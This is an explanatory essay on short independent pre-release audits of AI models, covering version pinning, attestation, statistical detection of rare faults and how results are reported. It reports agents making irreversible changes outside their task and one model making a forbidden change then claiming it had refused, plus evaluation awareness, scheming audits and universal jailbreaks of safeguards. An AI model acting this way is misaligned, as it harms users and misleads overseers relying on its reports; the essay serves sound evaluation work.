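# Time-limited independent audits of AI models before release, and how they are reported

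## What these audits are and where their conventions come from

Before an AI company releases a new model, it may give outside specialists a fixed version of it for a fixed period, usually days or weeks, and ask them to look for safety and security faults. The specialists run the model, try to get past its safeguards, and record what they find. Safeguards are the filters, monitors, refusals and access limits meant to prevent misuse or harmful behaviour. The developer may then correct some of the faults before release. Most readers learn about the audit from the system card, which is the developer's published report on a model's testing and safeguards, though some auditors also publish their own accounts.

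Anyone who wants to rely on such an account needs to know what the auditors examined, how hard they looked, what they found, and what has changed since. A review of OpenAI's internal monitoring system provides an example, though it was not a pre-release audit. Two researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on the system as it stood on 21 July 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI later told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

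Public accounts of AI testing often omit at least one of the four parts. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) said that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports must include, although several organisations have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum conditions. The conventions below are therefore borrowed, mostly from software security, and current AI practice follows them only in part.

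### Audit, evaluation, red teaming, certification

People in the field use "audit" and related terms loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outside scrutiny of AI companies should develop, makes the most careful attempt to distinguish them.

An evaluation, in their usage, is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. For example, METR's time horizon estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model fails half the time. The result is a number, and someone else has to decide whether it is acceptable. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists the time horizon among the independent evaluations that inform the company's releases.

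In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and judges whether it can give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the standards that apply to it. For example, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage. METR reviewed the company's methods and the underlying evidence (evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards) to judge whether the evidence supported the report's claim. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which rank how much confidence an audit can support.

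The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, prefers to call red teaming "adversarial testing". Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) defines this as structured attempts to circumvent a model's safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour with techniques that malicious actors might use. For example, a tester might continue a conversation over many turns to see whether the model stops refusing. OpenAI separates this from expert probing, which estimates a model's capability rather than trying to break its safeguards. For expert probing, OpenAI asked biologists and other specialists to try realistic scenarios on a model that refuses nothing and to score how much help they got.

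In certification, a recognised body attests that a product or organisation meets a published standard, and often grants a mark to show it. The UL mark for consumer product safety, for example, goes on 22 billion products a year. AI companies hire conventional auditors to check their information security against established standards, but customers learn little from this about how a model behaves. There is not yet an agreed technical standard for certifying the safety of frontier models, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

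A time-limited audit before release is narrower than what Brundage and colleagues call "frontier AI auditing". They define that as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, together with evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They want auditors to look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and they wrote in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist.

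A pre-release audit has a narrower scope. It examines a release candidate, which is a version of a model, with its surrounding software, that the developer intends to release unless a blocking fault turns up. The work usually includes evaluations and some red teaming. It counts as an audit to the extent that the auditors test a claim or apply a stated rule, rather than only reporting scores.

### The software security review

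For decades, software companies have paid outsiders to look for security faults. The sequence of work is familiar enough that Anderson describes it in one sentence in *Collapsing the Security Review Cycle*. His firm, Sigma Prime, audits blockchain software, where a mistake can be hard to undo.

The sequence starts with a code freeze, when the developers stop changing the code so that everyone is working from the same version. The reviewers then read it, with tools and by hand, for mistakes an attacker could use. They deliver a bug report that lists each mistake, where it is in the code and what it would let an attacker do. The developers correct the mistakes, and the reviewers check the corrections, since a patch can fail to fix a mistake or introduce a new vulnerability.

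The freeze serves efficiency as much as rigour, because reviewers spend every hour on code that will ship. But it slows down a team in a hurry. Anderson describes a client that was finishing critical code every two weeks with the help of AI coding tools, when his firm would normally have allowed about four weeks to review that much. AI tools had sped up the reviewers too, but by less, because the manual reading that finds the hardest bugs still took around 60 percent of the audit.

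Anderson's firm adopted a rolling review. The reviewers examine one baseline commit (a saved state of the code with its own identifier) as thoroughly as they would frozen code, then examine changes as they arrive, and finish by reviewing a single final commit. This takes more reviewer hours, since somebody may read the same function three times. Anderson states explicitly that the report and the auditors' opinion apply to that final commit.

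 Developers can do without the freeze, in other words, but not without one identifiable thing at the end that the opinion is about.

Penetration testing is the other source of these conventions, and its methods are closer to those of AI audits. Hired experts attack a running system as real intruders would, but under agreed rules. They then report the weaknesses they found, ranked by severity, explain how an attacker could exploit them, and recommend fixes. The experts and their client often go through several rounds of this process.

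### What carries over to a model

An invented example, which will serve from here on, makes the comparison easier. A developer plans to release a model under the working name RC-2 and gives outside auditors ten working days with it. That limit, agreed before the audit starts, is its time box. The auditors record three findings, a finding being one fault with its evidence:

- F1: a method of bypassing a safeguard works in 12 of 30 attempts.
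- F2: when the model works as an agent, carrying out tasks in many steps with tools, it acts outside its assigned task in 3 of 300 runs.
- F3: the serving software, which passes requests to the model and returns its answers, fails to keep some of the logs it should.

The developer makes corrections and names the new version RC-3. Neither the company nor the numbers are real.

F3 is an ordinary software fault, so every step of the software review applies to it unchanged. A reviewer can open the code, point to where the logging call is missing, and read the correction afterwards.

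F1 and F2 have no such place. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Researchers can study parts of a model's internal workings, but nobody can tell from the weights how it will respond to a given request, so the auditors have to run the model and count how often a behaviour occurs. The count also varies. The Frontier Model Forum warns that frontier models are inherently nondeterministic, and that small changes in a prompt or in the settings can shift results by surprising amounts.

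The report therefore still lists findings, but an entry becomes a frequency under stated conditions. Suppose the bypass in F1 works 40 percent of the time. A second team making another 30 independent attempts would see between 7 and 17 successes about 95 percent of the time, so a count of 9 would not contradict the auditors. By contrast, a second reviewer who finds the logging call in place has shown that F3 is wrong.

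In principle, a developer can freeze a model just as it can freeze code, but outsiders have trouble confirming that it has. Brundage and colleagues report that providers have swapped in weaker or compressed models under heavy load without telling evaluators, and that updates during testing have invalidated earlier results.

The analogy is weakest for corrections. A programmer who repairs F3 changes a few lines, which the reviewer can read, but a developer who trains the model further to remove F1 changes weights that also affect its answers to other requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that behavioural training often makes only shallow modifications and leaves the harmful capability accessible. The auditor therefore has to run new attacks on RC-3, using variations on the original bypass, and also look for new faults. The old order of work still makes sense, and Patricia Paskov of the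 AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described much the same cycle to NPR, with testing, fixes and then more testing before the decision to release.

### Who does the work now

Brundage and colleagues find that dedicated safety evaluation is concentrated in a handful of specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes, which together probably have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI.

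METR mainly tests how well models complete long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get. They found safety issues that the developers then addressed. Among the commercial firms, Irregular tests models' hacking ability, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards resist attack.

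The audits mostly cover biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and deception. Outside assessors have examined companies' monitoring and internal procedures much less often. Most assessors have used the same interface as ordinary customers, and they have rarely had more than a few weeks to work.

Some evaluators now think this arrangement focuses testing in the wrong place. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that outside tests have often covered only the final checkpoint (a saved state of a model's weights at one point in training) shortly before release. Severe risks can arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally, and many depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself. A model can also recognise, or appear to recognise, that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which can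 make its good behaviour hard to interpret.

These objections have had some effect. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for work inside the company. This is a step towards embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

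Apollo's assignment is an audit in the strict sense because it starts from claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Ten days with RC-2 could not settle claims like these, but could answer a smaller question that is still worth asking: whether the version about to be released has faults that a short, competent search will find.

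### What "checkable" means

Calling an audit checkable means only that, if it is wrong, someone other than the auditor and the developer could find out. The term covers three separate requirements.

An audit report must let another party identify exactly which model the auditors tested. "An early version of the model" is too vague; the report needs to name the version, such as RC-2, and describe what it consisted of. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that repeating a test may require a near-identical version of the model, which is often difficult to arrange.

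Another party must be able to repeat the test or, failing that, inspect its records. To repeat F1, they would need the prompts, the settings, the number of attempts and the rule for deciding what counted as a bypass. Brundage and colleagues find that many published evaluations omit details of this kind. There can be a good reason to omit them, since publishing a working bypass could help people misuse the model. In that case, an independent reader can study the records in confidence. OpenAI did something close to this for its open-weight model gpt-oss. It had retrained the model to estimate the worst a malicious actor could do with it, an experiment few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat. So OpenAI gave assessors its methods and results over several weeks, and recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others.

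Finally, others must be able to see what would overturn the conclusion. A critic could challenge "RC-2 left its assigned task in 3 of 300 runs, with these tools and these instructions" by showing that the auditors misjudged several runs, or that the developer has since given the model different tools. "RC-2 is low-risk" is too vague to challenge in this way. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state conditions such as the tools and instructions alongside their findings, and to withdraw a conclusion when a key condition no longer holds.

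An audit can meet one of these demands and fail another. A developer might publish an exact identifier for RC-2 but keep every prompt secret, or a laboratory might run a fully public test on a model that nobody can later identify. The ten days of work covered RC-2, so how much a customer can learn from them about RC-3 depends on how exactly somebody recorded the difference between the two.

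## Fixing the version that is audited

Version pinning means identifying the audited system so exactly that an outsider could detect any later change to it. Without an exact record of RC-2, no one can record how RC-3 differs from it.

A model's name does not identify a fixed version, because developers keep the name while they change the model. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it continually updates its models. The scores it gives there for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. The name "GPT-5.5" may therefore refer to different versions in different cards.

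A model's name is even less reliable when another company runs the model. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and many providers sell access to them through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 of these services with Meta's own weights and found that 11 produced measurably different text. Some services' text differed from the original model's more than a different model's text would have.

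### The manifest for RC-2

A manifest lists every component and setting in the audited version. This one, for the invented RC-2, also lists which findings the auditors would have to recheck if a given line changed.

| Component | RC-2 (invented) | Recheck if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Checkpoint 412, with a digest of all weight files | F1, F2 |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit, as planned for release | F1, F2 |
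| System prompt | Text 14, full copy held by the auditors | F1, F2 |
| Reasoning setting | High | F1, F2 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95 | F1, F2 |
| Tools | File editor; command line without internet access | F2 |
| Harness | Agent software, build 38; stops after 200 steps | F2 |
| Safeguard classifiers | Input filter 5.2, output filter 5.1, with thresholds | F1 |
| Routing | Every request goes to RC-2; no fallback model | F1, F2 |
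| Serving software | Build 118, with logging settings | F3 |

The weights are the first thing to fix because further training changes a model's behavior well beyond what the training targets. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on computer code, then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After only 42 training steps, their statistical test detected a change in its continuations more than half the time.

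Numerical precision is the number of bits the computer uses for each weight. Providers often reduce it to compress the model and make it cheaper to run, sometimes with no visible loss in performance. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the larger of two Llama 3 models scored about 35.6 percent on a mathematics benchmark both before and after compression to 8 bits. The smaller model's score fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent, though the researchers ran the test only four times.

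The system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before a user's request, and it can include safety rules. OpenAI uses it to set out when an agent must ask the user for confirmation, partly so that it can update this policy quickly. It also used extra prompting to stop earlier models from overwriting users' data, and tested those models with the prompting in place. A developer could therefore make RC-2 more or less likely to leave its assigned task (F2) by editing the system prompt, without changing the weights.

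The reasoning setting controls how much work the model does before it answers. Because performance varies with effort, OpenAI now publishes a curve across several effort levels rather than one score. In a test of whether models could train other models, more effort sometimes made them do worse because they optimised too narrowly for the evaluation. Sampling settings such as temperature and top-p control how random the choice of each word is.

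The harness matters most for agents. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model carries out a task. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", a new product made of always-on agents that run on Astra. The model's name is the same, but an always-on agent has more opportunities to go wrong than one that answers a question and finishes.

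Safeguard classifiers are separate models that inspect requests, answers or the main model's internal activity and can block a response, so they can greatly change a test result. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6, which are single attack patterns that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. With blocking switched off, its best attack let the model complete 83.0 percent of a set of hacking tasks. With the safeguards in place at the time, the model completed 10.0 percent, and after further corrections it completed none. OpenAI separately trains the classifiers that inspect internal activity for each model, because the activity patterns differ between models. Retraining the main model might therefore weaken a classifier even if nobody has edited that classifier.

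Routing decides which model answers a request. OpenAI, for instance, lets users retry blocked requests on less capable models and runs more permissive settings for vetted security researchers and biologists. An audit of one of these setups does not cover the others.

### How an outsider could check

A manifest is the developer's own account, so others need a way to check it. The simplest check for the weights is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing one bit of the file changes the digest, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same digest. The developer would compute the digest when the audit starts, and the auditors would print it in their report. At release, anyone with the shipped weights could compute their digest and compare it with the one in the report.

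For most commercial models, though, only the developer holds the weights. The digest also identifies a file on a disk, while customers use a running service that may have loaded a different file. If two digests differ, comparing them can't show whether the developer ran one more training step or replaced the model.

The developer can digitally sign the file's digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered the file since. An auditor could sign the same digest to record which weights it received. Neither signature proves that the service is using that file.

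#### Tests inside attested hardware

Special hardware can close part of this gap. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor, designed so that even the owner of the machine cannot read or alter what runs there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose using one as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test code and data. Both load their material into the environment, so neither has to show it to the other.
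2. The environment computes digests of everything it has received and runs the tests.
3. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that ties those digests to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model, the environment checks that the weights have the audited digest and stops if they do not. Each answer comes with its own attestation.

Their prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to 4 bits, on ordinary processors at Amazon. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without the protection, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of that gap came from the choice of processor. Cai and colleagues ran another small Llama model on an Nvidia graphics processor with such an environment built in, and lost less than 3 percent of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests.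 Neither group tested a model of frontier size. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the protection did not yet extend across several graphics processors, which large models need.

Everyone involved must also trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found attacks on such environments. The protocol suits a fixed benchmark better than people who invent new attacks as they go. Still, it produces an attestation for each answer, so in an audit like RC-2's, the auditors could attach one to each of the 12 successful attempts in F1. The developer could not then claim that some other model had given those answers. The safeguard classifiers would have to run inside the environment too, or the attestation would not cover them.

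#### Comparing outputs

Without access to the weights or to special hardware, an outsider can still compare what two services write. Gao and colleagues treat this as a statistical question. They take a trusted copy of the model and the service under suspicion, give both the same 25 or so prompts, and collect about ten answers to each from both. They then count the positions at which two answers contain the same token, and calculate

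*difference = agreement within A + agreement within B − 2 × agreement between A and B*

where each agreement is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. If A and B are the same model, answers from different sources should agree about as often as answers from one source, and the difference should be close to zero. To decide how large a difference chance alone could produce, the researchers draw both sets of answers from the trusted copy many times and recalculate.

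The test had a median power of 77.4 percent across several kinds of alteration, including compression and hidden watermarks, meaning that it typically detected a real change about three times in four. It was much less likely to detect an alteration when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Testing a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

A provider can hide a change fairly easily. Cai and colleagues found that when only one request in five went to an 8-bit version of a large Llama model, the same kind of test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it rarely detected 8-bit compression even when every request went to the compressed version. These results are far less encouraging than the 77.4 percent, a median that also covers easier changes. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model.

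Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which some APIs return to show how likely the model considered each token. But the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, and log probabilities vary slightly with hardware and software even when the weights are identical. In March 2025, Anthropic's API did not return them.

The most recent method uses much simpler questions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose a letter, a number or a colour from a short list. Models differ in which options they tend to choose. For each of five questions, the researchers store 1,000 answers from a trusted source, then collect 50 from the service they want to check. They test each question separately and combine the five results into one probability.

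Researchers tried this test on 16 models from ten families. For the four they studied most closely, it was right more than 99.5 percent of the time when the model had been either completely replaced by another or not replaced at all. Each check used 250 requests and cost under five cents.

Their results also show why a manifest has to cover more than weights. When they kept the model and changed only its settings, the test often reported a mismatch. For some models, even a neutral system prompt or a small change in temperature could be enough. Yet two of the four models passed every time under certain drastic changes. The test therefore cannot identify which component changed or prove that none did. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, applied Gao and colleagues' test to three of them and cautions that a pass does not certify faithful serving, since the test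 covers only the samples it compared.

All these tests need a trusted reference, which the auditors are well placed to make before release. On their first day with RC-2, they could collect the 5,000 answers that Miao and colleagues' method requires, which cost less than a dollar for the models in that study. They could then repeat the short check during the audit and again on the public service. At the usual 5 percent threshold, ten daily checks on an unchanged model would produce at least one false alarm about 40 percent of the time, if the checks were independent.

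For an audit of safeguards, the larger weakness is that asking for a colour is unlikely to trigger a misuse filter. So the check could pass on every day of the audit even if the developer rewrote the classifiers that F1 depends on during that time.

### When a different version ships

Auditors sometimes examine an early checkpoint, and the developer then releases a later one. This has happened often enough that developers have terms for it. In its *o3 mini system card*, from early 2025, OpenAI distinguished a "near-final" checkpoint from the launched one. Red teaming and two studies of persuasion with human subjects had covered only the near-final version. OpenAI described the later changes as small and incremental, and judged that the conclusions still held. Readers can see which results came from which checkpoint, but they have to trust OpenAI's judgment that the changes did not matter.

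The system card for an earlier model, o1, was harder to interpret. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained that most of the testing it reported was not done on the released version of o1, which he discovered only after writing a first draft of his analysis.

When the Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies about outside testing, OpenAI replied that assessors of its o3 model had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. That is better than providing only early checkpoints, but in its reply OpenAI did not say which version each result came from. It also said that the UK AI Security Institute received "an early version of the safeguards".

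The evaluators' own descriptions are not much more exact. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists the models the group has tested before release. It describes the tested version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as an early snapshot, that of GPT-5.4 as a near-final checkpoint and that of GPT-5.5 as a "representative final checkpoint", but for GPT-5.2 it gives only the model's name. These phrases roughly indicate how close the tested version was to the released one, but "representative" is somebody's judgement. A digest beside each entry would let anyone with access to the weights check whether a "final" checkpoint was identical to the released model.

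An audit of an early checkpoint can still be useful, since a later change that a statistical test can detect may have no bearing on safety. But the audit supports a claim about the checkpoint the auditors tested, and the developer needs a further argument that the claim also holds for the released version. The most convincing way to show this would be to repeat some of the same tests on that version.

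If the developer updates a classifier but leaves the weights unchanged, the digest of the weights will still match, but the bypass in F1 might now fail every time or work every time. Developers routinely make such changes during testing. Four private firms attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards for more than a month from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI revised the safeguards in response during that period. The UK AI Security Institute tested in rounds and found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round, often developing them within hours. This process probably improved the safeguards, but it means the statement "outside experts tested GPT-5.6's safeguards" refers to a series of systems. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration for GPT-5.5.

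Compression raises a different problem, because the developer may regard the smaller version as the same model. Schnabl and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the developer loads the full model into the trusted environment. The environment compresses the model and publishes a signed statement linking the digests of the two versions, so outsiders can be confident that one came from the other. The researchers suggest that a developer could use this to show that an audit of the compressed model is a valid approximation of an audit of the full one.

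That goes beyond the evidence. The signed statement proves where the compressed model came from, and the loss of five points on a mathematics test shows that such a model can behave differently from the original. In Schnabl and colleagues' trials, the 4-bit model answered 51.4 percent of questions correctly on a general knowledge benchmark and the uncompressed model 58.9 percent, although the two also differed in other settings. None of these figures measures the effect on safeguards, which could be larger or smaller. It is safer to choose the release format before the audit and test the model in that format, which is why RC-2's manifest specifies 8 bits "as planned for release".

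### Reviewing changes as they arrive

Developers can reasonably object that ten working days is too long to leave a model unchanged. According to Apollo's list, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 5 March, so ten working days is half the time between those releases. Developers can also object on safety grounds, because one who learns of a serious bypass on the second day ought to start fixing it.

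A model is a set of files, so the developer can leave one copy unchanged for the auditors while improving another. This easily answers part of the objection. The problem comes later, when the company wants to release the improved copy and the auditors have spent ten days on the earlier one.

Anderson describes a more complete answer for software, a rolling review that starts from a baseline and ends with one final version. In the most intensive form of this review, his firm's engineers join the client's daily work. They comment on each proposed change before it is added to the code, and review several together when they make up one feature. They also learn why the developers made each change, which recovers some of the time lost to rereading.

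For a model, the manifest could serve as the baseline, with each change to one of its lines recorded in a log. If the developer tightened RC-2's output filter on the fourth day, the auditors would repeat the 30 attempts behind F1 but would not need to retest F2. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that, after release, major changes trigger a new review and automated monitoring check for drift in the configuration and the API's behaviour.

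The method works less well for weights, because nobody can read a change to them the way Anderson's engineers read a change to a program. If the developer retrained RC-2 on the eighth day, the auditors would have to treat all behavioural results so far as applying to an older model, and they would have two days left to test the new one. The outside testing of GPT-5.6 was much like a rolling review, with attackers and developers taking turns. Anderson's procedure adds a last stage, in which the reviewers examine one identified final version.

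In an audit run this way, the auditors also need to report how long they spent on the version that shipped. "Ten working days" would be accurate for the whole engagement, but they would have spent only two of those days on that version.

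## What a time-limited search can and cannot show

The time box for RC-2 sets the day its auditors must stop, but not how much work they do before then. One person could spend ten working days typing prompts by hand, while six people with good software could run thousands of attacks in the same period. To judge the search, a reader needs to know the dates, how many people worked and for how long, how many attempts they made, how many tokens the model could use in each attempt, and how much money they spent.

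Audits also differ in how much access auditors have to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, auditors send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as log probabilities, or lets auditors train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives a full view of the activity inside the model as it answers.

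Deeper access can partly make up for a short audit, because auditors who can see log probabilities need fewer samples to estimate how often a behavior occurs. But they need time to use that access. Extra information about the model does not replace time either, because some faults, such as a hidden backdoor, are very hard to find from outside even for people who know exactly what went into the training data.

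### How long auditors get

Charnock and colleagues grade the time outsiders get with a model, from no access before release, through less than a week and one to three weeks, to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, twice what RC-2's auditors have. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, but four firms have since spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards.

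They argue that auditors with three weeks or less mostly rely on public benchmarks and existing tools, and find the obvious vulnerabilities. These auditors rarely have time to design a new test, build software around the model to bring out its abilities, or repeat a test that went wrong. With longer access, auditors can do all of this and can also discover that an alarming early result was a mistake, so a longer audit may reduce concerns about a model as well as add to them.

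Longer audits place a greater burden on the developer. Its staff have to supervise the auditors, the release may have to wait, and the developer may change the model in the meantime. Charnock and colleagues assume throughout that the number of auditors stays the same, so more days mean more expert hours. A real audit could easily use fewer people over a longer period, such as one person for a month.

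### The chance of seeing a rare fault

For faults that appear at random, the number of runs matters more than the number of days. Suppose a fault appears in a proportion *p* of a model's runs. The chance that a single run does not show it is 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next, the chance that all *n* runs miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditors see it at least once in every other case:

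*chance of seeing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

RC-2's auditors ran it as an agent 300 times. If it has a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, their chance of seeing it was 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, they would need 2,995 runs, the smallest *n* for which 0.999ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs | Chance in 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
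|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 29,956 |

A developer with enough computers could run 3,000 agents side by side overnight, but there may not be enough time to check the results. If a person needs five minutes to read the record of each run, reading all 3,000 takes 250 hours. Three people working eight hours a day would need more than ten days.

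Auditors can use the same formula to work out what they can conclude when a behavior never appears. Suppose RC-2 never tried to switch off its own logging in 300 runs. The highest rate that would still give a clean result at least 5 percent of the time is the solution to (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, or about 1 percent. This is the 95 percent upper bound, and it is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

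A failure rate just below a 1 percent bound would still mean nearly 100 failures a day in a service that handles 10,000 tasks daily. Finding a few failures also leaves the true rate uncertain. In F2, the agent acted outside its task in 3 of 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

A clean result also gives less reassurance about rare harms than about common ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts on which a model produces nothing harmful. This result raises the odds that the model's harm rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent by a factor of about 14, but it raises the odds that the rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size are adequate for common harms, but that no affordable number of prompts would be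 enough for the rarest and most serious ones.

### One clean run

Some audits run each task only once. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested how much an auditor misses that way. He gave agents tasks in a simulated business system and reset its database before every run. After each run, software compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. Nine models worked on 20 tasks, usually 8 or 16 times each, for 2,128 runs in total.

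No model did damage on every run of any task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task in which it should have stopped to wait for approval. In Khurdi's main set, 13 pairs of a model and a task produced damage at least once. On average, a single run of one of these pairs would have shown no damage 80 percent of the time. In a separate set of models he had held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5 percent, but this came from only five pairs, fewer than the eight he had required in advance.

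Khurdi's 80 percent average could not have exceeded 87.5 percent, because he ran each of the 13 pairs eight times and the lowest rate of damage he could record was one in eight. He would have missed most rarer faults, and a single run would miss those almost every time. He also designed the tasks to provoke damage and ran them all in one simulated environment, so the rates do not show how often agents cause damage in ordinary work.

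Khurdi argues that audits before release cannot certify an agent that takes actions. His data are stronger evidence against relying on single runs than against audits in general. He calculates that about 18 runs would give an auditor a 95 percent chance of catching the fault in Opus 4.6. However, an auditor does not know beforehand how many runs a fault will take to find, and the number could be far higher.

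### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task may not be. Suppose RC-2's 300 runs consisted of 30 tasks with ten runs each. If a certain fault always appears on some tasks and never on others, repeating a task adds no information, and the auditors have made only 30 observations. If they never see the fault, their upper bound is then 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent. The correct bound is usually between these two. If the results clustered by task as much as they did across Khurdi's confirmation and frontier models, the usual correction for clustering would count the 300 runs as about 103 independent ones, and the bound would be about 3 percent.

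Published results often leave out the information a reader needs to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares cases in which developers reported zero or almost zero failures. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks and gave the model 30 attempts at each, while Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the difficulty. None of these counts can be used directly as *n* in the formula. When a developer reports "0%" without the number of trials, a reader cannot tell whether there were no failures or the developer rounded a small rate down to zero.

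The tasks also have to resemble what the model will do after release. A thousand runs without a problem on short programming exercises are little evidence of how an agent will behave when it manages a company's servers for a week. The model may also behave better during the audit because it recognises that it is being tested.

Auditors also do not know in advance which kinds of failure to count. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by estimating the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic Good-Turing estimate is the share of runs that produced a kind of failure seen exactly once. If one of the three runs in F2 deleted a file, another changed a setting and the third edited someone else's code, the estimate is 3 in 300, or 1 percent. If all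 three made the same kind of deletion, the estimate is zero, although the real chance may well be higher.

Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound that remains valid however often the auditors check it. An ordinary bound is calculated as if the number of runs had been fixed beforehand, so it is too optimistic when auditors stop because the results look good, as people naturally do. With the new method, auditors can check after every run and stop once the bound falls below a limit they have chosen. However, the runs must be independent samples of the tasks users will bring, or the auditors must know how their sample differs, which they can usually only guess before release.

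A deeper problem with the formula is that attackers don't sample at random. F1's 12 successes in 30 attempts show how reliably one bypass works once somebody has thought of it. The chance that a tester thinks of it within ten days depends on skill, tools and luck, and random prompts can't measure that chance, however many are run. If the auditors had found no bypass, they could not have calculated an upper bound from the number of things they tried.

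Finally, auditors have to recognise a fault when it occurs. In 12 of 16 runs of Khurdi's approval task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then wrote that it had refused. An auditor who read only the final messages would have recorded 12 refusals. If the auditors' checks catch only half the occurrences of a one-in-1,000 fault, their chance of finding it in 300 runs drops from 26 to 14 percent.

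### How much work each attempt gets

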